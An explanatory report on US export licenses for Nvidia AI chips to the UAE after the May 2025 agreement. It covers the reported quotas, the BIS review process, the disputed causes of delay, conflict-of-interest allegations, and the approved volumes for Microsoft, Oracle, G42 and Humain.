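# US export licenses for AI chips under the 2025 US–UAE AI agreement

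## What the May 2025 agreement promised and why shipments still needed licenses

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a technology agreement, on May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Press reports said it would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of the most advanced AI chips a year. The agreement did not itself authorize any shipments. Anyone sending such chips to the UAE still needed an export license, a US government permit to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad, usually with conditions.

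The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues export licenses, released new guidance the week of Trump's Gulf tour. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* reports that a department official said the guidance effectively meant any of the deals would need the department's approval. Both American and Emirati buyers needed that approval until July 2026, when BIS exempted the UAE government and a list of named companies.

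### The companies and the campus

The central company on the Emirati side is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to a Reuters story in Malay Mail, G42's shareholders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the AI chip market, designs the hardware at issue. The other parties are the big US cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, which rent out computing from their data centers over a network. One of them, Microsoft, announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024.

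G42 had to shed Chinese ties to get that far. A group of US scholars visited the UAE in late 2024, and four of them described the trip in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A G42 representative told the group that the company was scrapping $1.7–2 billion of Chinese hardware, some of it from Huawei, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. The paper also gives reasons for doubt, including a Bloomberg report that G42's Chinese shareholdings went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon.

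US officials had two worries about chips in the Gulf. One was diversion, which means moving exported chips to a user or country that the license does not allow. The other was remote access, since a customer in China could use chips in Abu Dhabi over a network. The US government already used licensing to handle both before Trump took office. The CSIS paper mentions reports that the government approved licenses in late 2024 for Nvidia H100 chips bound for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.

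In May 2025, the two presidents unveiled a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity (the industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, that G42 would build and then operate with several US companies. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* cites an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 2 kilowatts a chip. At that ratio, the reported yearly quota of 500,000 chips would need about one gigawatt, so the quota and the campus's capacity are at least of the same order of magnitude.

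The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that its partners announced a week after Trump's visit. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's website. Cisco and SoftBank are also partners, and Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, the company's most advanced product in late 2025. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to its *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

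As of September 2026 that date still stood, but the plan for the rest of the campus was changing. Iranian attacks on the Gulf states that host American forces damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) expected the $30 billion first phase to go ahead on its original site, with added protection, and the remaining capacity to be spread across data centers around the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. In mid-2026 the UAE Embassy in Washington gave a higher figure for the whole campus, saying 500 megawatts would come online during the year.

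### What the governments published and what unnamed sources reported

None of the official documents from May 2025 specifies a number of chips. The joint text, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four short paragraphs long and contains nothing about export licenses. The United States commits to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt data center that meets "robust US security standards". The two governments also promise to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days.

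The American statements add detail about security and who would run the data centers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists UAE commitments to align its national security regulations further with those of the United States, including strong protections against diversion, and to match its own data centers with equally large ones in the United States. The Commerce Department's release reserves the campus's computing power for US hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers", and it commits both governments to stricter checks on who the customers are. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X, as The National reported, that the United States would authorize an advanced data center in the UAE only if it worked with operators and cloud providers approved by the US government, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI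 and Amazon's cloud arm. His statement concerned future licensing decisions and did not itself grant any approvals. Reuters noted at the time, in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL, that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned greater access to advanced chips.

The quota figures come from people who spoke anonymously to reporters in the days around the visit. In a May 13 Bloomberg story, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) described a deal under negotiation for 500,000 chips a year through 2027. One fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centers in the UAE. Two sources gave Reuters the same split on May 15, or 100,000 chips a year for G42, and said the arrangement would run at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030. Both agencies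 warned that the terms could still change, and one Reuters source said opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. Because the two agencies reported matching figures, a draft with these numbers probably existed, but no official document from that month establishes whether they survived into a final text.

The reported quota was not fully defined. One of the Reuters sources said that a future working group would define what counted as an advanced chip and set the security requirements. The definition matters because chips differ in power. Bloomberg's sources put G42's total at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. If G42 received 100,000 chips a year for three years, each would need the computing power of three to five H100s to reach that total. According to Reuters, the quota could refer to the Blackwell chips then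 on sale or to the Rubin generation due after them, and a fixed number of chips would provide more computing power with each new generation.

Bloomberg and Reuters both reported that G42 would get several times what earlier rules allowed, but they used different baselines. Bloomberg put the amount at about four times what G42 itself could have bought under the Biden administration's framework, while Reuters put it at three to four times what would have been available to the UAE.

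The working group in the official framework had the broader task of implementing the agreement and monitoring progress. It first met on March 26, 2026, more than ten months after the announcement, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). The 30-day deadline applied to establishing the group, not to meeting, so the delay does not prove a broken promise. But the two governments must have settled any chip and security questions before then in another forum. After the meeting, the State Department restated the American commitment to continued chip access but still made it conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported.

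### How the UAE came to need a license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to require export licenses. The department uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it extended the controls to other countries, including the UAE, out of concern that China might get the chips through intermediaries.

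The 2023 controls used Country Groups, the EAR lists that help decide which exports to a country need a license. The UAE was on several of these lists, as BIS explained in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register in July 2026. It was in Group B, whose members can receive many goods under standing exceptions to the license requirements, but also in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which concerns missile technology. The chip controls covered destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they were also in the favored groups A:5 or A:6. Because the UAE was in D:4, AI chips exported there needed a license.

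The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that since November 17, 2023, a license has also been required for any entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Group D:5 country, wherever the entity itself is located. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's data center in Abu Dhabi would have needed a license both because it was in the UAE and because its owner was Chinese.

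In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips worldwide and added a control on the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most advanced AI models. According to Reuters, it sorted countries into three tiers: some had unlimited access to chips, a middle tier that included the Gulf states had limited access, and countries of concern such as China and Russia had none. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, the day of the announcement in Abu Dhabi.

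On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and replace it at a later date (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime.

A year later, Commerce had still not formally rescinded the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the matter. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, which therefore remained legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before putting it into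 effect. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion.

This dispute changed little for the UAE, because exports there needed a license on either view. The worldwide requirement formally remained, but according to the Federal Register notice, BIS enforced it only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were outside the favored groups, and for entities with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau. The UAE was in D:4. The May 13 announcement removed the Biden-era limit on how many chips a middle-tier country could receive, but no published replacement specified what a buyer in Abu Dhabi had to do to win approval, and BIS would decide each application individually.

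### How an application becomes a license

Suppose a US cloud company wants to install GB300 systems in an Abu Dhabi data center. Under part 748 of the EAR, the applicant for an export from the United States must be the exporter and must be in the United States, so G42 could not apply itself and depended on its American supplier or partner to do so. The exporter files through a BIS electronic system, and BIS estimates that a submission takes 29.7 minutes.

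The form covers the items, their quantity and value, their intended use, and each party to the transaction. The two most important parties are the ultimate consignee, which receives the goods abroad, and the end user, which finally uses them. In a data center these can be different companies. A customer who rents the chips over a network receives no goods, so the list of parties alone does not establish who may compute with them, and the license conditions must specify it.

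Part 750 of the EAR lays out the review. BIS has nine days to do its first checks and refer the application to any other departments with an interest in it. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President.

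The regulations allow 90 days for all of this, but the count pauses in several situations, such as when BIS is waiting for more information from the applicant or for assurances from a foreign government. An application that depends on Emirati security promises can therefore take far longer than 90 calendar days without exceeding the limit.

An approved license normally lasts four years and covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It is subject to any conditions the departments attach, which the exporter must pass on to the parties they bind.

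The Export Control Reform Act makes license applications and the decisions on them confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. The public mostly learns of a license when the company that holds it or an official discloses it.

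## Why the licenses took months and who disputed the pace

The regulations allow 90 days for a license decision, so an exporter who filed in the week of Trump's visit might have expected an answer by mid-August 2025. The first known approvals for the UAE under Trump went to Microsoft in September, and G42 waited until November. The companies' filing dates are not public, so outsiders can only measure the delay from the May announcement.

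### How the delay unfolded

In June 2025, five unnamed sources told Reuters that the deal was far from final. According to the story, US officials had not decided what security conditions to attach to the chips or how to enforce the agreement (published in The New Arab as *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*). Four of the sources said the administration had no clear timeline. On July 10, Bloomberg's sources said the Commerce Department had still not approved any shipments for the deals from Trump's Gulf tour (carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

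The Wall Street Journal reported on July 16 that officials' worries about China were holding up the chips. The Commerce Department did not plan to approve any for G42, according to Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips to company*. By early October, the Journal's sources instead attributed the delay to the UAE's failure to finalize its promised investments in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted those settled before he approved the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*.

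A week later, Bloomberg reported in *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), published on NDTV, that BIS had recently licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle. In November, Microsoft disclosed that its licenses dated from September, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). BIS had therefore approved some chips before the Journal described the deal as stalled. The Journal's sources may not have known this, or they may have meant the rest of the deal.

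Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. On-the-record statements, mostly from Lutnick, White House adviser David Sacks and spokespeople, defend a policy or a person but do not explain why a particular license took as long as it did.

### Fear of diversion and the missing security terms

Four of Reuters' June sources said US officials were wary of the UAE's closeness to China. Four also said that some in the administration doubted the country could keep American technology from US adversaries, whatever its intentions. The sources did not say whether any new evidence had emerged, but the older evidence was substantial. The UAE had held exercises with the Chinese military and had deployed Huawei's 5G equipment over US objections during Trump's first term. Reuters also mentioned an organized ring that smuggled AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE.

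In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more specific allegation, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). US intelligence had assessed in 2022 that G42 passed technology to Huawei, and that China then used it to improve two of its missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The assessment predates G42's removal of its Chinese hardware, so it is at most evidence about the company's past conduct.

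Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who helped design the deal, said in July 2025 that fears of diversion had "been wildly blown out of proportion" (Fudzilla, 2025). There is now little doubt that chips have been smuggled to China. Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged the smuggling in closed-door testimony to Congress. His testimony does not show that chips leaked from a licensed data center in Abu Dhabi, which is the risk the UAE licenses had to address.

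The order of the approvals fits the explanation that fear of diversion caused the delay, since American operators got licenses first and the company that most worried US officials got them later. But that fear was at least as old as the 2023 controls, and BIS eventually issued the licenses anyway. The timing has to be explained by how long it took to set conditions that addressed the fear and that both governments could accept.

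That work had barely started in June. Two of the Reuters sources expected the United States to ban Chinese technology at the campus and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals there, but Abu Dhabi still had to see the terms and could ask for changes. In July, Bloomberg's sources said officials were divided over the security implications of the sales. As late as October, some officials told Bloomberg that the May accord lacked detailed enough security conditions.

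If a September 2025 New York Times investigation is right, some of the delay after May came from a decision to leave security guarantees until after the deal was announced. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 75 people and is reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*. It reports that several officials had wanted the UAE to guarantee up front that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that further demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could work out security guarantees afterwards. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, argued that the deal had to be done before the president's trip.

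The missing terms have the broadest support of the reported causes. Reuters, Bloomberg and the Times each reported them from their own sources, and the official texts from May contain little detail, which is consistent with those sources' accounts.

### Lutnick's condition and the dollar-for-dollar rule

According to TipRanks's summary of the Journal's report, Lutnick supported the deal at first but later pressed the Emiratis to finalize their investments before his department authorized deliveries. That condition rests on a rule Bloomberg described in October, which requires the UAE to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it receives.

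Suppose an American cloud company wants to send 20,000 chips to Abu Dhabi at $50,000 each. The shipment is worth $1 billion, so the UAE has to invest the same amount in the United States. If it has firm plans for only $400 million, then on a strict reading only 8,000 chips can go and the other 12,000 have to wait. The first round was apparently about this size. Wallstreetcn (2025), citing the Journal, reports at least $1 billion of investment by the end of 2025 for at least $1 billion of chips.

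This rule is separate from the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE made the pledge in March 2025, two months before the chip agreement, and the White House described it in May as a previous commitment. As of October the UAE had not broken it down into specific projects, according to Bloomberg. At the assumed $50,000 a chip, the full reported quota of 500,000 chips would require $25 billion of matching investment a year, far less than the pledge's average of $140 billion a year. It is unclear whether matched investments also count toward the $1.4 trillion.

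There is fairly good evidence that this condition affected the timing. A US official told Bloomberg that the October licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment, and people familiar with the licenses said future permits would depend partly on how those plans progressed. The Journal had given a matching account a week earlier. Under this condition, an exporter such as Oracle could file a flawless application and still have to wait for a foreign government to commit money elsewhere.

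It is harder to establish who was to blame. Tom's Hardware reported that some people privately blamed Lutnick for the slowdown, while others said the Emiratis were slow to commit funds. Both complaints can be true, because Lutnick set a condition and the UAE took months to meet it.

### A slow licensing office

BIS was also slow in general. On August 1, 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stalled and that turmoil had left the bureau nearly paralyzed, according to two sources. One US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The story, carried by Marine Link as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), describes buyouts, resignations and unfilled posts. Some staff accused Kessler, the head of BIS, of micromanaging, and two sources said he had urged them to limit contact with companies. Kessler did not respond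 to Reuters.

Official figures show that the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20 percent, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026). GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found in June 2025 that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs despite a growing workload. More than a year later, former Commerce officials described Lutnick's tenure with the words "chaos" and "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

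None of these accounts attributes the UAE delay to a staff shortage, and an application that cabinet members were following seems unlikely to have sat unread in a queue. Still, limited capacity may well have added weeks, since support from senior officials evidently did not guarantee a quick license. In mid-July the government assured Nvidia that it would get licenses to sell its H20 chip to China, and Lutnick publicly confirmed the policy, but two weeks later BIS had still not issued any, according to Reuters' sources. A staff shortage is a weak explanation for the months that officials spent arguing over terms and investments.

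### The case for speed and the case for waiting

Sacks argued most openly for speed. He thought the United States would lead in AI if the world's data centers ran on American chips, and he told colleagues that sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited with appropriate safeguards, according to the Times. He also argued that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. That arrangement would address part of the concern about G42, but not the concern about remote access.

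The other supporters had money at stake. Nvidia stood to gain a huge market, and the Journal's sources described Huang as frustrated by the delay, although an Nvidia executive reportedly had no concerns about the deal's progress. Microsoft's chip shipments were part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the UAE. Some Emirati officials had grown frustrated with the pace of approvals, according to Bloomberg. After the October licenses left out G42, the company argued publicly that its security measures made it a safe owner of advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

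The Journal's October report also described Sacks as frustrated, according to investingLive (2025), which suggested a rift with Lutnick. White House spokesperson Kush Desai responded that both men "are integral to the President's AI agenda" and were working diligently to get deals done. In the quoted statement, he rejected the impression of a rift but did not directly address whether the two disagreed about the timing. Lutnick did not oppose the exports, and his reported quarrel with the Emiratis was about payment. A few weeks after Trump's trip, he told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips, subject to his earlier condition about approved American operators.

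Administration officials who wanted to wait thought the United States had given away too much. An earlier plan would have approved up to about 100,000 chips a year. A new proposal in early May raised that to 500,000, and some officials felt the country got too little in return, particularly on China. Other negotiators complained to the Times that Sacks's open support had weakened their leverage. Trump had already fired one of the main skeptics, David Feith, who handled technology on the National Security Council and had promoted a plan to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. Trump fired him in early April after meeting the activist Laura Loomer, who said her objections to Feith had nothing to do with chips.

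In a letter of May 19, eight Senate Democrats led by Elizabeth Warren urged Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to reconsider the Gulf deals (Senate Democrats, 2025). They warned that the Chinese military could gain access to the data centers and train models there for use against American troops. They also objected that the deals would move AI infrastructure abroad and put foreign buyers ahead of American start-ups during a chip shortage, in exchange for "illusory promises of foreign investment".

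Some of these objections have held up better than others. The senators wrote as though the deals had already approved the sales, when every shipment still needed a license. Their evidence for the shortage included OpenAI's struggle to get enough chips, but OpenAI was about to become a main customer of the Abu Dhabi campus, so it would use some of the exported chips. Lutnick's matching condition partly addressed the complaint about illusory investment, but not the one about military access, which depended on security terms that did not yet exist. Reuters' sources said in June that some Republicans also opposed the deal because of the UAE's ties to China.

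### Would Huawei have filled the gap?

"If we don't provide the technology, then our global competitors will," Sacks said in July 2025. He and his allies mainly meant Huawei. Bloomberg had just reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering quantities in the low thousands of its older Ascend 910B chips. Huawei also offered remote access to a system in China built with the newer 910C, which it was not ready to export because supplies were limited. The Emirati parties, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest, according to Bloomberg's sources.

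An offer of 5,000 Huawei chips, for example, would equal 1 percent of the reported American quota, even before accounting for the chips' weaker performance. US officials and Huawei itself estimated that its Ascend chips trailed Nvidia's by a generation or more. A senior Trump official put Huawei's total output for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while Chinese demand exceeded a million. Huawei could not have replaced the American shipments that year even if it had sent the UAE every chip it made.

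Supporters of the deal also worried that Huawei would sign up customers with small sales and ship larger volumes later. Kessler told lawmakers in June not to take too much comfort in China's low production. The estimate of 200,000 also left out a stockpile of 2.9 million Ascend components that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Saudi Arabia seemed more open to a purchase, and one of Bloomberg's sources described talks there as advanced.

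For the UAE in 2025, the evidence favors the officials who thought the United States had time to negotiate. They argued that Nvidia's dominance gave Washington the leverage to impose stricter security conditions, and the lack of Emirati interest in Huawei's offer suggests they were right. A few more months of negotiation carried little risk of losing the UAE as a customer. That conclusion doesn't extend to an open-ended refusal, because the size of Huawei's offer in one summer is poor evidence of the risk over a longer period.

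### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Critics also dispute why the administration agreed to the chip exports. The Trump and Witkoff families founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. Two transactions connect the company to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, and press accounts sometimes conflate the two.

The first is a 49 percent stake in World Liberty itself, which a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy for $500 million. Two of his lieutenants signed the contract four days before Trump took office in January 2025. The Journal revealed the purchase on January 31, 2026, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, according to press reports that House Oversight Democrats (2026) cited. The deal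 also gave two G42 executives seats on World Liberty's five-member board.

The second transaction involved $2 billion and World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token with a fixed price of one dollar. The Decoder's *UAE poured billions into Trump-linked crypto firm as U.S. weighed chip deal* reports that an Emirati investment firm put the $2 billion into World Liberty, while *Senators press Trump administration over envoy's possible financial conflicts, letter says* (Zengerle, 2025) reports that the money went into the stablecoin. According to fuller accounts, MGX, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, acquired $2 billion of USD1 and used the coins to pay for a stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance received the coins, and World Liberty held the dollars behind them, which it could invest for its own profit. At an assumed return of 4 percent, that would earn $80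 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation. The Times put the likely gain in the tens of millions annually.

World Liberty announced the MGX transaction two weeks before the chip agreement. The Times found no evidence that either side explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, but it found overlapping roles. Witkoff pressed for the chip exports while his family's company was securing the MGX business, and Fiacc Larkin, a G42 executive, worked for World Liberty at the same time. Sacks had a White House ethics waiver that let him take part in decisions that might affect his own holdings.

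Everyone involved who has commented denies a connection. World Liberty called any link between the stake and the chip decisions "100% false". The White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage, and that Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins and picked USD1 for business and compliance reasons.

The licensing delay is a small piece of evidence that the payments did not buy fast treatment, if that was their purpose, because Sheikh Tahnoon's own company waited longer than the American ones. The delay has less bearing on the larger quota in the May agreement, which dissenting officials had fought and which included a share for G42.

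Democrats have asked several offices to investigate. The State Department's inspector general acknowledged a request from Senators Warren and Elissa Slotkin in December 2025 without committing to an inquiry, according to Middle East Eye's *State Department watchdog asked to investigate senior Trump officials*. In February 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to examine whether the stake influenced the licenses and whether career staff or political appointees made the decisions. There is no public sign that either office opened an investigation.

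The dispute reached a federal court in October 2026, when a shareholder of Circle sued Trump, Witkoff and World Liberty, which competes with Circle. The suit relies on the constitutional ban on presidents accepting benefits from foreign governments without the consent of Congress (Henderson 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). World Liberty replied that it complies with all US laws, and the court had not ruled on any of the allegations when Henderson reported the case.

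## What was approved for Microsoft, Oracle, G42 and Humain, and what arrived

Between September and November 2025, BIS approved exports of Nvidia chips for at least two American companies in the UAE, Microsoft and Oracle, and then for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Microsoft and the Commerce Department published quantities in different units, and no figure for Oracle is public. Deliveries are harder to track than approvals because the few shipment announcements included no numbers.

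### Microsoft and Oracle

BIS approved Microsoft's licenses in September 2025, but the company disclosed them only on November 3, in a blog post about its investments in the UAE. Microsoft (2025) wrote that the licenses let it ship "the equivalent of 60,400 additional A100 chips" in the form of GB300s. Microsoft counts different models in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. It had already accumulated 21,500 A100 equivalents in the country under licenses from the Biden administration, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips.

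On October 9, Bloomberg reported a round of licenses for Oracle and other American companies that left out G42. Its sources would not name all the other recipients, according to the story on NDTV, and a US official would say only that the licenses were worth several billion dollars.

It is unclear whether Microsoft's licenses were part of the round Bloomberg described. Bloomberg called that round the first permits for Nvidia AI chips to the UAE since Trump took office, and Microsoft later said it was the first company to get any under Trump. Both statements can be true if Microsoft was one of the unnamed recipients. If Microsoft got its licenses separately and earlier, Bloomberg was wrong to call the round the first. The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) called Microsoft "one of the first" companies to secure licenses in September, which fits Microsoft being one of several recipients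 in the same round.

An interview with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, fits less well with the idea that the two batches were the same. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Smith predicted that other American cloud companies would expand in the UAE after Microsoft's approval. Semafor's examples included Oracle, which already had licenses according to Bloomberg. None of these sources shows that the two batches were the same, but an overlap seems more likely than not, so adding Microsoft's chips to Bloomberg's several billion dollars could count some chips twice.

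Smith also told Semafor that Microsoft had been about to run out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said. He had an interest in faster licensing, both for Microsoft and as a board member of G42, which was still waiting. But the claim is plausible, since Microsoft estimated that 59.4 percent of the UAE's population used generative AI, the highest share in the world.

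The evening before Microsoft's announcement, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump seemed to rule out such exports. Asked whether he would let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to China, he said no and added that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". The Associated Press noted the apparent contradiction in its story in Fortune. BIS had already licensed GB300s for Abu Dhabi when the interview aired.

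Trump's remark did not describe his administration's licensing policy. He was answering a question about China, and he may have thought of chips in an American company's data center as staying in American hands. That could reconcile the remark with the approval for Microsoft, but not with the one for G42, which the Commerce Department announced 17 days after he spoke.

### How many chips Microsoft could ship

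The 60,400 figure is in A100 equivalents. Each GB300 does the work of several A100s, so the actual number of GB300s is far smaller. The Associated Press treated the figure as a count of actual chips when it reported that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", including GB300s.

Nvidia's specifications allow a rough conversion. The A100 datasheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. GB300s come in racks of 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of the AI work. Nvidia rates a full rack at 360,000 trillion operations per second, or 5,000 trillion per GPU. Unlike the A100 figure, the rack's rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the nominal speed. Without sparsity, a GB300 GPU reaches 2,500 trillion, the figure the cloud provider Verda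 lists.

One GB300 GPU therefore equals about eight A100s (2,500 ÷ 312), so 60,400 A100 equivalents are roughly 7,500 GB300s, or 105 racks. The ratio is also eight at 8-bit precision.

Microsoft has not published its conversion method, and the count depends on the method used. US export rules measure chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and takes the highest result across precisions. The GB300 scores especially high because it is fast at 4-bit precision. By this measure, one GB300 equals twelve A100s, which would lower the count for Microsoft's shipment to about 5,000 GPUs.

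Nvidia also uses names like "GB300" for a module, or "superchip", that combines several processors. It describes the previous model, the GB200, as a superchip with one general-purpose processor and two GPUs. If a GB300 is a similar module, Microsoft could ship about 3,800 modules instead of 7,500 single GPUs. The computing power would be the same, because Microsoft stated it in A100 equivalents.

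The new licenses bring Microsoft's total to 81,900 A100 equivalents, which by the company's own figures would be 3.8 times its previous total in the UAE. Semafor wrote that the licenses would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power there, perhaps because it counted only the addition, which is 2.8 times the previous total.

At an assumed $50,000 each, Microsoft's 7,500 GPUs would cost about $375 million. If Microsoft's licenses were in the batch Bloomberg reported, most of the several billion dollars in licenses went to Oracle and to companies that Bloomberg's sources did not name.

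### G42 and Humain

The Commerce Department announced the approvals for G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", subject to security and reporting requirements. It is unclear from the wording whether they had to share that amount, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported 35,000 for each. The limit is on computing power, so a company could presumably buy more chips if it chose a less powerful model.

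With eight A100s to one GB300 GPU, and with "GB300" taken to mean a single GPU, the approvals compare as follows:

| Recipient and approval | A100 equivalents | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Biden-era licenses | 21,500 | 2,700 |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 | 7,500 |
| Microsoft, total | 81,900 | 10,200 |
| G42, November 2025 (maximum) | 280,000 | 35,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 (maximum) | 280,000 | 35,000 |

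G42 waited longer than Microsoft but got permission for about 3.4 times as much computing power as Microsoft's old and new licenses combined. The ratio would be about five by the measure used in the export rules.

Sacks had given an assurance that American companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. Under the reported four-to-one split, American companies would get 140,000 chips if G42 got 35,000. Microsoft's new licenses cover about a twentieth of those 140,000. Oracle and the unnamed companies may have received much more, but $3 billion, for example, would buy only 60,000 chips at $50,000 each. The approvals known by the end of November were probably still some way from the four-to-one split.

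G42's allowance is probably 35,000 single GPUs, though it would be 70,000 if a GB300 means a module with two GPUs. The Commerce Department wrote of "chips" and Bloomberg of "processors", which suggests single GPUs, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also counts 72 chips to a rack. Estimates of power use support the same reading. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, assumes 500,000 chips for a gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or about 2.9 kilowatts each. SemiAnalysis puts the rated power of one GPU at 1.4 kilowatts, so either estimate leaves room for its share of cooling and other equipment. Two GPUs would use 2.8 kilowatts before cooling and other equipment, which is more than the first estimate and nearly all of the second.

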